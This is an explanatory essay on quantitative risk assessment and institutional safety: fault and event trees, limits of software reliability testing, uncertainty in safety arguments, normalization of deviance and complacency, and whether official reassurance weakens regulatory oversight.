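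The health goal for prompt death is about 5 in 10 million a year. A plant exactly at the release guideline meets it if a large early release would give the average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of prompt death, because 0.05 × 1/100,000 is 5 in 10 million. The goal for cancer is about 2 in a million a year, so a plant at the core-damage guideline meets it if core damage would give the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. Together, the two guidelines imply that the containment building may let through a large early release in at most one in ten cases of core damage.

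Rockets fail too often to meet a limit like the one for airliners, so American launch rules limit the harm a failure may do to the public. Under the *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a launch may go ahead only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. An analyst calculates this by multiplying the chance of each kind of failure by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding up the results. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

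Suppose a rocket fails in 1 launch out of 50, and debris from a failure would injure 0.004 people on average. The expected number of casualties per launch is 0.02 × 0.004, or 0.8 in 10,000, so the rocket meets the limit. But the operator also needs a way to abort the flight, or a sufficient record of reliability, if any foreseeable type of failure would, if it happened, cause more than 0.001 expected casualties outside the areas the operator controls. This rocket exceeds that level by a factor of four. This requirement is more robust than the overall limit because an operator cannot avoid it by calculating that failure is improbable.

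The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends the same limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch, partly because it should mean no expected public casualties for many years. With 200 launches a year, all at the limit, one person would be hurt about every 50 years, and with 2,000 launches a year, about every five years.

### Fault trees and event trees

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers estimate the chance of an accident using two kinds of diagram. Fault trees trace an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees trace a disturbance forward through the successes and failures that could follow.

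Take an imaginary reactor that needs electricity to keep its cooling pumps running. If the outside supply fails, either of two diesel generators can power the pumps through a shared switchboard. Each generator fails to start 1 time in 100, and the switchboard fails 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree for "no emergency power" has two branches:

- Both generators fail. Both events have to happen, so the analyst multiplies: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
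- The switchboard fails, with a chance of 0.0001.

Either branch is enough to cut the power, so the analyst adds them, which gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. (Strictly, one should subtract the tiny chance that both happen at once.)

The event tree uses this result. The plant loses outside power once every ten years. If emergency power then fails, the crew has an even chance of restoring power before the core is damaged. If they are too late, the containment fails early 1 time in 10.

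| What happens after the outside supply fails | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.1 × 0.9998 | about 1 in 10 |
| It fails, but the crew restores power in time | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Core damage, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 9 in 1 million |
| Core damage and a large early release | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |

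The last two rows add up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, a tenth of the NRC's guideline. A real analysis would repeat this for leaks, fires, earthquakes and many other disturbances, then add up the results.

Multiplying the generators' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures comes from dirty fuel in a shared tank, which stops both. The chance that both fail is then slightly over 0.001, about ten times the first estimate, and the chance of core damage from this cause rises about sixfold. A third generator on the same tank would hardly help, because dirty fuel would still stop all three 1 time in 1,000. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate the chance of all three failing as 1 in a million.

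A flood could be even worse. If a flood once every 1,000 years cuts the outside supply, drowns both generators and keeps the crew out, the plant's chance of core damage is at least 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the guideline and a hundred times the event tree's estimate, even if every number in the tree is correct. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators.

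The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and it counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include leaking fluids, local fires, maintenance errors and a sensor that feeds several systems. Manufacturers must also check which systems sit next to each other in each zone of the aircraft, because a diagram of the systems' functions would not show that two separate wires run through the same hole.

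The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the chance that a pilot or mechanic makes a mistake. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly. This sets the failure rate of the crew's response at zero, an assumption that became important in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### What testing can prove

For modest claims, a tester can avoid these assumptions by running the system and counting failures. If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

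To show that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure, which may be expensive but is possible. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running continuously, the test would take 340 years, and the count would have to start again after any failure or significant design change.

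In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, ten copies of the system would have to run for about 114,000 years before a tester could expect to see one failure. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

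They allowed one theoretical exception. If a program acts only once a day in service but a computer can test it ten times a second, the testing could take little more than a year. This doesn't help with flight controls, which respond to new inputs at least ten times a second in service.

### Why software is harder

Metal parts wear out in ways engineers can measure, but a program fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake that has been in it from the start. Engineers have tried several ways to show, with a feasible amount of testing, that a program's failure rate is very low.

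Testers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

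Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a worse fault, and ruling that out requires another long run of the program.

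Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once per million runs, at least two fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. But different programmers can make the same mistake, especially on the same difficult input. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

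As with the shared fuel tank, a common cause can make the versions fail together, but here nobody can find it by inspection. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If they were independent, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was about 1,000 times safer than it is. Tests can refute the assumption of independence but cannot confirm it at such low failure rates.

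Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available in 1993 could validate such low failure rates in a system that relies on complex software. But they did not think this made the requirements meaningless, and they objected to exempting software from numerical limits that apply to everything else. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, settling for failure rates that tests can confirm or giving up on proving the rates by experiment.

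In practice, regulators mostly don't require proof that software meets a numerical failure rate. Complex systems can't be tested exhaustively, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for specifying, reviewing and checking the design. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the process has to be. This is reasonable, since careful work removes errors, but it shows how carefully people built the software, not how often it will fail. A flight computer can therefore meet the standard for catastrophic failures without its makers having demonstrated a one-in-a-billion failure rate for its software, though someone who reads that it meets the standard may think they have.

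### The record of similar designs

Airliners are extremely safe, but the sociologist John Downer argues in "The Aviation Paradox" (2017) that tests and calculations cannot explain how anyone knows this. In his view, the real evidence is the service record of earlier aircraft. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, investigators study the failures, and manufacturers change their designs slowly enough for what they learn to apply to new models. Reactors are fewer and more varied, so he thinks similar calculations for them deserve much less trust.

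The FAA's own guidance partly supports him. The FAA says it has kept the values from the Concorde era because the safety record in service continues to be acceptable. For simple and conventional systems, it may also accept good experience with closely similar systems in place of a calculation.

The 3/*n* rule shows how much the industries differ. Confirming a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's power reactors have together run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in many different designs, and several have melted down.

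If Downer is right, the more a new design differs from its predecessors, the weaker the industry's safety record is as evidence that the design is safe. It is hard to decide how much similarity is enough, because two aircraft can share most of their parts yet differ in the one system that causes an accident. The FAA expects manufacturers who rely on similarity to identify the differences, but somebody still has to judge which ones matter.

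### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Every calculation so far gives the chance of an accident on the condition that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If *X* is the accident and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

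Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the report is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

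If the same doubts applied to the imaginary reactor, the calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 would rise by only about a tenth. The correction therefore matters most for the very small figures that sound most reassuring.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals give. The errors can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. American weapons designers predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity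 heats the planet from within.

Some people feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

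An estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall, although an error in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower. A more serious problem, which Ord and colleagues admit, is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flawed argument doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. In the collider case, when the two researchers corrected the flaw, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The formula is better for showing how much confidence a tiny estimate requires than for producing a new one.

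*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains why a court should not simply accept extremely low risk estimates. It mentions a physicist who spoke of collider risks below 1 in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure, even if the collider is harmless.

A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three separate reasons why any black holes the collider made would be harmless. They also recommend having different people repeat the calculations and a "red team" try to show that the danger is real. Like backup generators, these precautions can fail together, because two teams that learned the same physics or trust the same data can make the same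 mistake.

### What the calculations are still good for

Engineers who defend these methods often concede that the total is unreliable, but they value the analysis because it makes them trace how an accident could happen and shows which parts matter most. In the reactor example, the switchboard contributes as much risk as both generators together. A better generator would leave the switchboard's half of the risk in place, while a second switchboard would remove most of it. That comparison still holds if the totals for both branches are too low by the same factor, but not if the error is mostly in one of them. With dirty fuel in the shared tank, for example, the generators would contribute about ten times as much risk as the switchboard. The FAA recommends fault trees for finding obscure failures that could defeat an otherwise safe design, and says that numbers should supplement engineering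 judgement, not replace it.

Reactor history gives this defence some support. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear plants. Three years later, a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but the panel still thought the method useful. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let coolant escape.

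This defence justifies using the calculation to improve a design, but not treating a total just under the threshold as proof that the design is safe enough. A fault tree also cannot rank a failure that the analysts left out. The American Code of Federal Regulations deals with part of this problem by requiring launch operators to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in their safety analysis, and to resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

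## How long periods without accidents lead to complacency

Comparing each flight with the safety analysis helps only if people still treat an unexpected result as a warning. They tend to do so less and less after years without an accident. The written threshold can stay the same while this happens, because people can pay less attention without changing any rule.

### What a run of successes proves

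The space shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger broke up in January 1986. At 95% confidence, that record was consistent with a loss rate as high as 11.7% per flight, or about one flight in nine. If the true rate was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%.

A run of successes is still some evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that loss rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely. After 24 successes, she should raise her probability for the lower rate from 50% to about 55%. Because the change is so small, ignoring the record would be a much smaller mistake than treating the question as settled.

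A longer record can mislead people too. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), the sociologist William Freudenburg describes the oil port of Valdez, Alaska, where more than 8,000 tankers called over about twelve years without a catastrophe. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez hit a charted reef marked by a flashing red light and spilled some 11 million gallons of oil. By the 3/*n* rule, 8,000 tankers without a catastrophe imply that the chance of one was probably below 1 in 2,700 per tanker. But the port handled nearly 700 tankers a year, so the record was still compatible with a catastrophe every four years. Those early tankers had also sailed under closer supervision than the Exxon Valdez, so their record was a poor guide to the risk in 1989.

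### Near misses that people count as successes

People can judge a near miss much as they judge a success, although it shows how an accident could happen and ought to make them more cautious. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the ratings of both differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

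Dillon and Tinsley had people run the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs for the students who took part. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less probable. A lower estimate of the risk could have justified their choice, since the survival of earlier rovers may mean that the hazard is less dangerous than the failure data suggest. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it did not account for the result. If the same thing happens at a chemical plant, the staff can behave as if the plant had become safer even though the probability in the safety case has not changed.

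Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied people facing a hurricane and oil rigs in the path of a storm. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred take more precautions. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman says that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. For example, he says, every nurse has seen breaches of infection control that infected nobody, and many conclude that the rules can be broken safely, a belief that becomes deadly when a patient arrives with Ebola.

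Dillon and Tinsley worked on both papers, so the later one extends their finding but is not an independent replication. A student who loses a simulated rover also has less at stake than a launch director. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and his colleagues studied real missions, using a database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, according to the engineering magazine Design World. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, BYU News reported in *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. This suggests that managers can counteract the effect, but it does not show that recognising more near misses prevented any losses.

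### Normalization of deviance

An organisation that keeps operating despite a recurring fault may gradually come to accept the fault as normal because it has done no visible harm so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She developed the idea from NASA's handling of damaged O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers kept making repairs that seemed to work, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

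Vaughan describes a repeating cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, after which the shuttle flew. When the next sign appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design.

Suppose a pipe's designers allow 1 millimetre of corrosion. An inspector finds 1.2 millimetres, and the engineers accept it because the pipe has held. If they allow a fifth more at every later review, they will accept more than 6 millimetres by the tenth. They will never have raised the limit by more than a fifth at once, and each time they will have been able to point out that the pipe had held so far.

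Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, because the presidential commission on the accident had given that impression. But the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules", she told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules*. This makes the problem harder to detect than misconduct. An auditor looking for skipped reviews would find few, because the engineers kept reviewing the fault and accepting more of it. Vigilance therefore depends on how bad a finding must be before staff stop the operation, as well as on how often they check.

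### Atrophy of vigilance

Freudenburg coined the phrase "atrophy of vigilance" for the decline in alertness he expected even in organisations with an above-average commitment to safety. The decline comes partly from boredom, as when a crew watches closely on its first trip among icebergs but not on its hundredth.

He considered budgets at least as important. Almost no organisation exists mainly to make its own operations safe. An oil company has to protect the coast while shipping oil, and when money is short, managers protect what they see as the core of the business. Safety staff have trouble defending their jobs because nobody can point to the accidents they prevented. Even a near miss can weaken their case if managers conclude that the existing precautions worked and are enough.

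Freudenburg also thought that departments come to care more about their routines than about their purpose. An agency may count the regulations it issues because that is easier than measuring whether plants have become safer.

In 1978 the Coast Guard shortened the distance for which local pilots guided tankers leaving Valdez. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the terminal, disbanded its emergency response team in 1982. From 1984 the Coast Guard cut its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36, reduced the radar's power and shortened the distance over which it had to track ships. After oil prices crashed in 1986, budget cuts put Alaska's environmental agency on a four-day week.

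The effects of cuts like these multiply. Suppose a port relies on the crew, a pilot and a radar operator to notice when a tanker is dangerously off course, and each misses 1 error in 10. If they fail independently, all three miss 1 in 1,000. If cuts and boredom raise each one's miss rate to 1 in 5, all three miss 1 in 125, which is eight times as many. With two dangerous errors a year, the expected interval between accidents falls from 500 years to about 60. Most managers would retire without an accident in either case, so the port's record would give them no reason to reverse the cuts.

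News of the deterioration may also fail to reach the people who set the budget. Freudenburg assumed, for illustration, a correlation of 0.7 between what an employee knows about a problem and what the employee's supervisor knows. Two levels up, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and seven levels up it is about 0.08. The calculation assumes that each manager learns only from the level directly below, so a chief executive who visits the control room can learn more. But subordinates often soften bad news, so less of it reaches the top than the calculation implies.

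There is little evidence that such decline is typical. Freudenburg's graph shows vigilance jumping after each accident and then declining until the next one, but it illustrates his argument and plots no data. The staffing figures come from journalists who investigated after the spill. To test the theory, researchers would need yearly figures on inspections and safety budgets from many ports, including those without accidents. The Valdez case shows that resources can shrink in this way under both a private consortium and public agencies, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

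### Whether vigilance can last

Researchers also disagree about how much sustained vigilance would achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that some technologies will have accidents however careful their operators are, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding backups may not help, since they make the system more complex and encourage people to take more risks.

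In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions, as one of its founders, Karlene Roberts, recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. It studied American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid, including a nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. This high-reliability school found that people in these organisations worried constantly about failure, distrusted simple explanations and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) also lists continuous training, learning from near misses and using simulation to imagine failures. The school concluded that organisations can avoid disasters by cultivating such habits.

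Perrow's side can cite Three Mile Island, where a small fault and the operators' mistaken picture of the plant led to a partial meltdown, and the near misses with American nuclear weapons that the political scientist Scott Sagan later collected. The high-reliability school can cite the millions of flights that controllers guide safely. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that each side can claim the other's examples. Sagan's near misses could mean that the United States was lucky, or that its defences worked.

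Leveson and colleagues find faults in both theories. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems that he considered most prone to accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing as much less prone, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' complexity from how often they failed, which would make the theory partly circular.

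Air traffic control, the high-reliability school's best example, is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Its record is therefore weak evidence that good habits can keep a tightly coupled system safe. Mathilde Bourrier (2011) also notes that the Berkeley group decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable. That is a reasonable way to find out how those organisations work, but it cannot show that the same habits would make another organisation safe, or that less reliable organisations lack them.

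The research also cannot show that the habits last. In 2018 a worn part on an old Pacific Gas and Electric transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in California. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The researchers had studied the company about thirty years before the fire, so they may have been right about what they saw at the time.

Controllers and carrier crews handle dozens of aircraft a day, and small mistakes show up within minutes, which keeps them alert. Most operators of dangerous technology lack this advantage. An emergency cooling system, for example, may stand idle for decades. Freudenburg similarly wrote that people seem to perform better in jobs that demand constant attention than in jobs where they only monitor equipment. The high-reliability findings are therefore weakest for work that gives people little to react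 to, where complacency is most likely.

Leveson and colleagues recommend removing the hazard so that safety depends less on vigilance. A plant that replaces a toxic chemical with a harmless one cannot release the toxic one, even if its staff become inattentive. This is usually better than adding another alarm or inspector, but it is not always possible, since a nuclear reactor needs radioactive fuel.

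### Judging complacency in hindsight

After an accident, investigators nearly always find warnings that people ignored. *Complacency the greatest risk of all* (Food Safety News, 2013) reports that the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed a "culture of complacency" and listed missed signals and poor sharing of information. But investigators make such findings already knowing that an accident happened. They rarely visit rigs that did not explode, where they might find just as many missed signals.

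Suppose 700 of an industry's 1,000 sites have overdue inspections. Ten sites have accidents in a year, and investigators find overdue inspections at eight of them. Because 70% of all sites had overdue inspections, about seven of the ten accidents would be expected at such sites even if the delays had no effect. The accident rate was 1.1% at sites with overdue inspections (8 of 700) and 0.7% at the others (2 of 300), a difference of less than double, and about 99% of the sites with overdue inspections had no accident. The eight cases are therefore weak evidence for the investigators' conclusion that neglect caused the industry's accidents.

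This objection is strong when a diagnosis rests only on what investigators noticed after an accident, but weaker when people recorded the problem beforehand. At Valdez, a 1976 state study forecast tanker accidents and urged double hulls and tug escorts beyond the reef that the Exxon Valdez later hit, but the Coast Guard and Alyeska rejected it. Emergency drills before the spill had also gone badly. But other ports presumably have gloomy forecasts that never came true, and a fair assessment would have to count those too.

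### Signs to measure before an accident

An authority can avoid much of the hindsight problem by choosing its measures in advance and applying them to every site. The following signs correspond to the processes described above, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A growing share of inspections is overdue | Safety work loses out when staff are busy | A one-off disruption, such as a strike |
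| More waivers are in force, and managers keep renewing them | Exceptions have become normal practice | The rule is out of date |
| Staff close more near-miss reports without action | People count lucky escapes as successes | Staff now report trivial events too |
| Safety staff fall in number relative to flights, ships or plants | Managers are cutting what seems unnecessary | Better equipment does some of the work |

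An authority should compare these figures with the original standard as well as with last year's, because yearly comparisons alone allow the kind of drift that Vaughan described. It also has to check what staff did about each finding. A low count of near misses is especially ambiguous, because the NASA data suggest that people recognise more of them when leaders care about safety. A falling count may therefore mean that the plant has improved or that its staff have stopped looking for near misses.

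Managers can also improve the figures without improving safety. If a regulator penalises overdue inspections, an operator can shorten each inspection or extend the deadlines. If it penalises open near-miss reports, staff can close them faster or write fewer. Inspectors can limit this by reading a random sample of closed reports and checking whether anyone repaired each fault.

Proving that any of these signs predicts disasters would take a long time. In an industry with 400 plants and one major accident per 1,000 plant-years, researchers would have about four accidents to study after a decade, too few to show reliably that plants with many waivers are twice as dangerous. They could study the far more common minor incidents instead, but only if those have the same causes as disasters, which is doubtful in some industries. A refinery, for example, can reduce slips and falls without making an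 explosion any less likely.

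## Whether official reassurance reduces oversight

Presidents, ministers and agency heads influence the budgets and priorities of the inspectors who oversee dangerous industries, and they often also tell the public how much to worry. Critics of such statements suspect that when officials play down a danger, the agencies responsible for controlling it also become less vigilant.

The suspicion that official reassurance reduces oversight can be tested by checking whether inspections, penalties, staff or powers fall by more after officials play down a danger than they otherwise would have. Suppose a minister calls a hazard trivial, and inspections drop from 1,000 a year to 800. In a similar industry that no minister mentioned, they drop from 1,000 to 850 because the government is cutting every agency's budget. The minister's words can explain about 50 of the 200 lost inspections, and perhaps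 none if the two industries differ in some other way.

In this section, official reassurance means only what officials say in public. It excludes orders to inspect less, which are themselves cuts in oversight. Including them would make the claim that reassurance reduces oversight true by definition.

### How words could reach inspectors

There are several routes by which a reassuring statement could weaken oversight, and each would leave different traces.

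| Route | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Legislators who think the danger is small spend the money elsewhere | Oversight falls when the next budget takes effect |
| Appointments | Leaders choose agency heads who share their view | Enforcement changes soon after a new head arrives |
| Inspectors' own beliefs | Inspectors come to see violations as harmless | Visits continue, but penalties become rarer |
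| Public demand | Fewer people complain or press their representatives | Complaints fall before inspections do |
| Firms' expectations | Companies expect leniency and take less care | Violations rise before inspections fall |

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. It can look for problems itself, which they called "police patrols", or wait for citizens and interest groups to report them, which they called "fire alarms". They argued that Congress mostly prefers to wait, because this uses fewer of its own resources. If so, people who believe officials' reassurances may stop making the complaints on which Congress depends.

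A minister who has promised that a plant is safe may also hesitate to order improvements, because the order would look like an admission that the promise was wrong. Oversight then fails to increase when new evidence warrants it, even if the number of inspections does not fall. This is much harder to see in an agency's statistics than a drop in inspections.

There is some evidence that official reassurance affects firms by changing what they expect from regulators. On 26 March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would relax enforcement of routine reporting rules where the pandemic made them harder to follow. According to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*, the agency also suggested that it might not seek penalties for pandemic-related breaches of pollution permits. Persico and Johnson (2021),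 in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties that had six or more industrial sites with counties that had fewer, before and after the announcement. Pollution rose 11.8% more in the counties with more sites.

The EPA's administrator rejected the study. This kind of comparison also can't fully rule out that lockdowns affected industrial counties differently from others. Even if the result is right, companies were responding to a promise of leniency. An official who merely says that pollution is harmless gives them much less reason to think they can pollute more without being punished.

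### Causes that could produce both the words and the cuts

Reassurance and weak oversight may go together because something else causes both. The best-known possible cause is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the classic 1971 account of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A captured minister might call a danger small and also cut inspections to please the same companies. The minister would then have cut inspections even without saying anything about the danger.

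*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, published in *Management Science*, tests industry influence on the EPA. It uses close elections, whose results are nearly a matter of chance, to compare firms with and without political connections. The two groups had similar emissions, but the connected firms faced less enforcement and lower penalties, especially if their politicians could influence the officials concerned. Counting investigations alone would have missed this difference, because the EPA investigated both groups equally often.

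Ideology can also cause both reassurance and reduced oversight. A president who thinks regulation costs too much may play down dangers and cut agencies for that reason. In his 2025 nuclear order, Trump both attacked the scientific basis of radiation limits and demanded staff cuts, so nobody can separate the effect of the argument from that of the demand. Sometimes the danger has fallen, in which case officials are right to say so and may also be right to inspect less.

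### What changes an agency's behaviour

Researchers have studied political control of American agencies for decades, but mostly through appointments, budgets and laws rather than what officials say. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, followed the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had the most influence, while budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations mattered less.

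An earlier study by Wood gives a more complicated picture. The graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Wood*, which aren't guaranteed to be accurate, describe his monthly data on the EPA's clean air work from 1977 to 1985. Reagan took office in January 1981 and replaced the agency's leaders with opponents of regulation, but enforcement jumped around the inauguration, apparently because staff did as much as they could before the cuts, and stayed high for several months. It fell when the budget for fiscal year 1982 took effect, and rebounded to its 1980 level after the agency's head resigned under pressure from Congress in March 1983.

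The EPA's staff knew that their president wanted less enforcement, but for a while they did more of it. Wood found that this resistance disappears in yearly data, making the agency look obedient. Any study that compares administrations by their annual totals could miss the same kind of resistance.

The two studies disagree about whether appointments or budgets matter more, perhaps partly because they covered different agencies. Both studies concern formal powers, and a new agency head can reassign staff and drop cases whatever anyone says about the danger. Reagan's appointees also objected to the cost of regulation at least as much as they denied the danger, so even a clear effect would not have shown what reassurance does.

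An agency head's words might still matter inside the agency. Penn Today reports that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese told Bloomberg that a leader who stresses a priority at every appearance can matter more than the size of the office that works on it. He was talking about civil rights at the EPA, and he expected the leader to push the change through management as well as speak about it.

### Enforcement under presidents who spoke differently

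If reassurance had a large effect, one might expect enforcement to follow changes in presidential rhetoric. The long record of the EPA fits this poorly. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) gives these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases sent to the Justice Department under Obama | 327 in his first year | 81 when he left office |
| Criminal enforcement actions under George W. Bush | 372 in 2005 | 176 when he left office |
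| Inspections under Obama | 11,000 in 2013 | about 9,500 in his last year |
| Inspections in Trump's first term, before the pandemic | | about 8,200 |

Civil referrals fell by three-quarters under Obama, who did not play down pollution. EPA inspections fell by about 500 a year between 2013 and 2016. If that trend had continued, the agency would have made about 8,000 inspections in 2019, slightly fewer than it made under Trump. This projection is crude because it uses only two data points, and the decline would have to level off eventually, but there is no sign in these figures that Trump's rhetoric sped it up. Bloomberg Law dates the decline in civil enforcement to 2008 and finds that it continued under both presidents.

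Ozymy, Menard and Jarrell (2021), in *Persistence or Partisanship*, examined 2,588 criminal prosecutions that followed EPA investigations between 1983 and 2019. Outcomes were more closely tied to shrinking budgets and the agency's own commitment to deterring serious crimes than to the president's party. They were not always much harsher under Democrats or much milder under Republicans. But criminal cases take years and involve the worst offenders, so they may be the part of enforcement least affected by a change in political mood.

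Workplace inspection figures support the claim less than they first appear to. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Enforcement Trends and Capacity Under the Trump Administration* (2026), which draws heavily on reports by labour groups, shows average federal inspections falling 14%, from about 38,100 a year under Obama to 32,600 in Trump's first three years. But inspections had already fallen to about 32,000 in fiscal 2016, Obama's last full year, partly because OSHA had begun to give its inspectors more credit for long and complex cases. The eight-year Obama average hides this earlier fall, which accounts for most of the apparent break between the two presidents.

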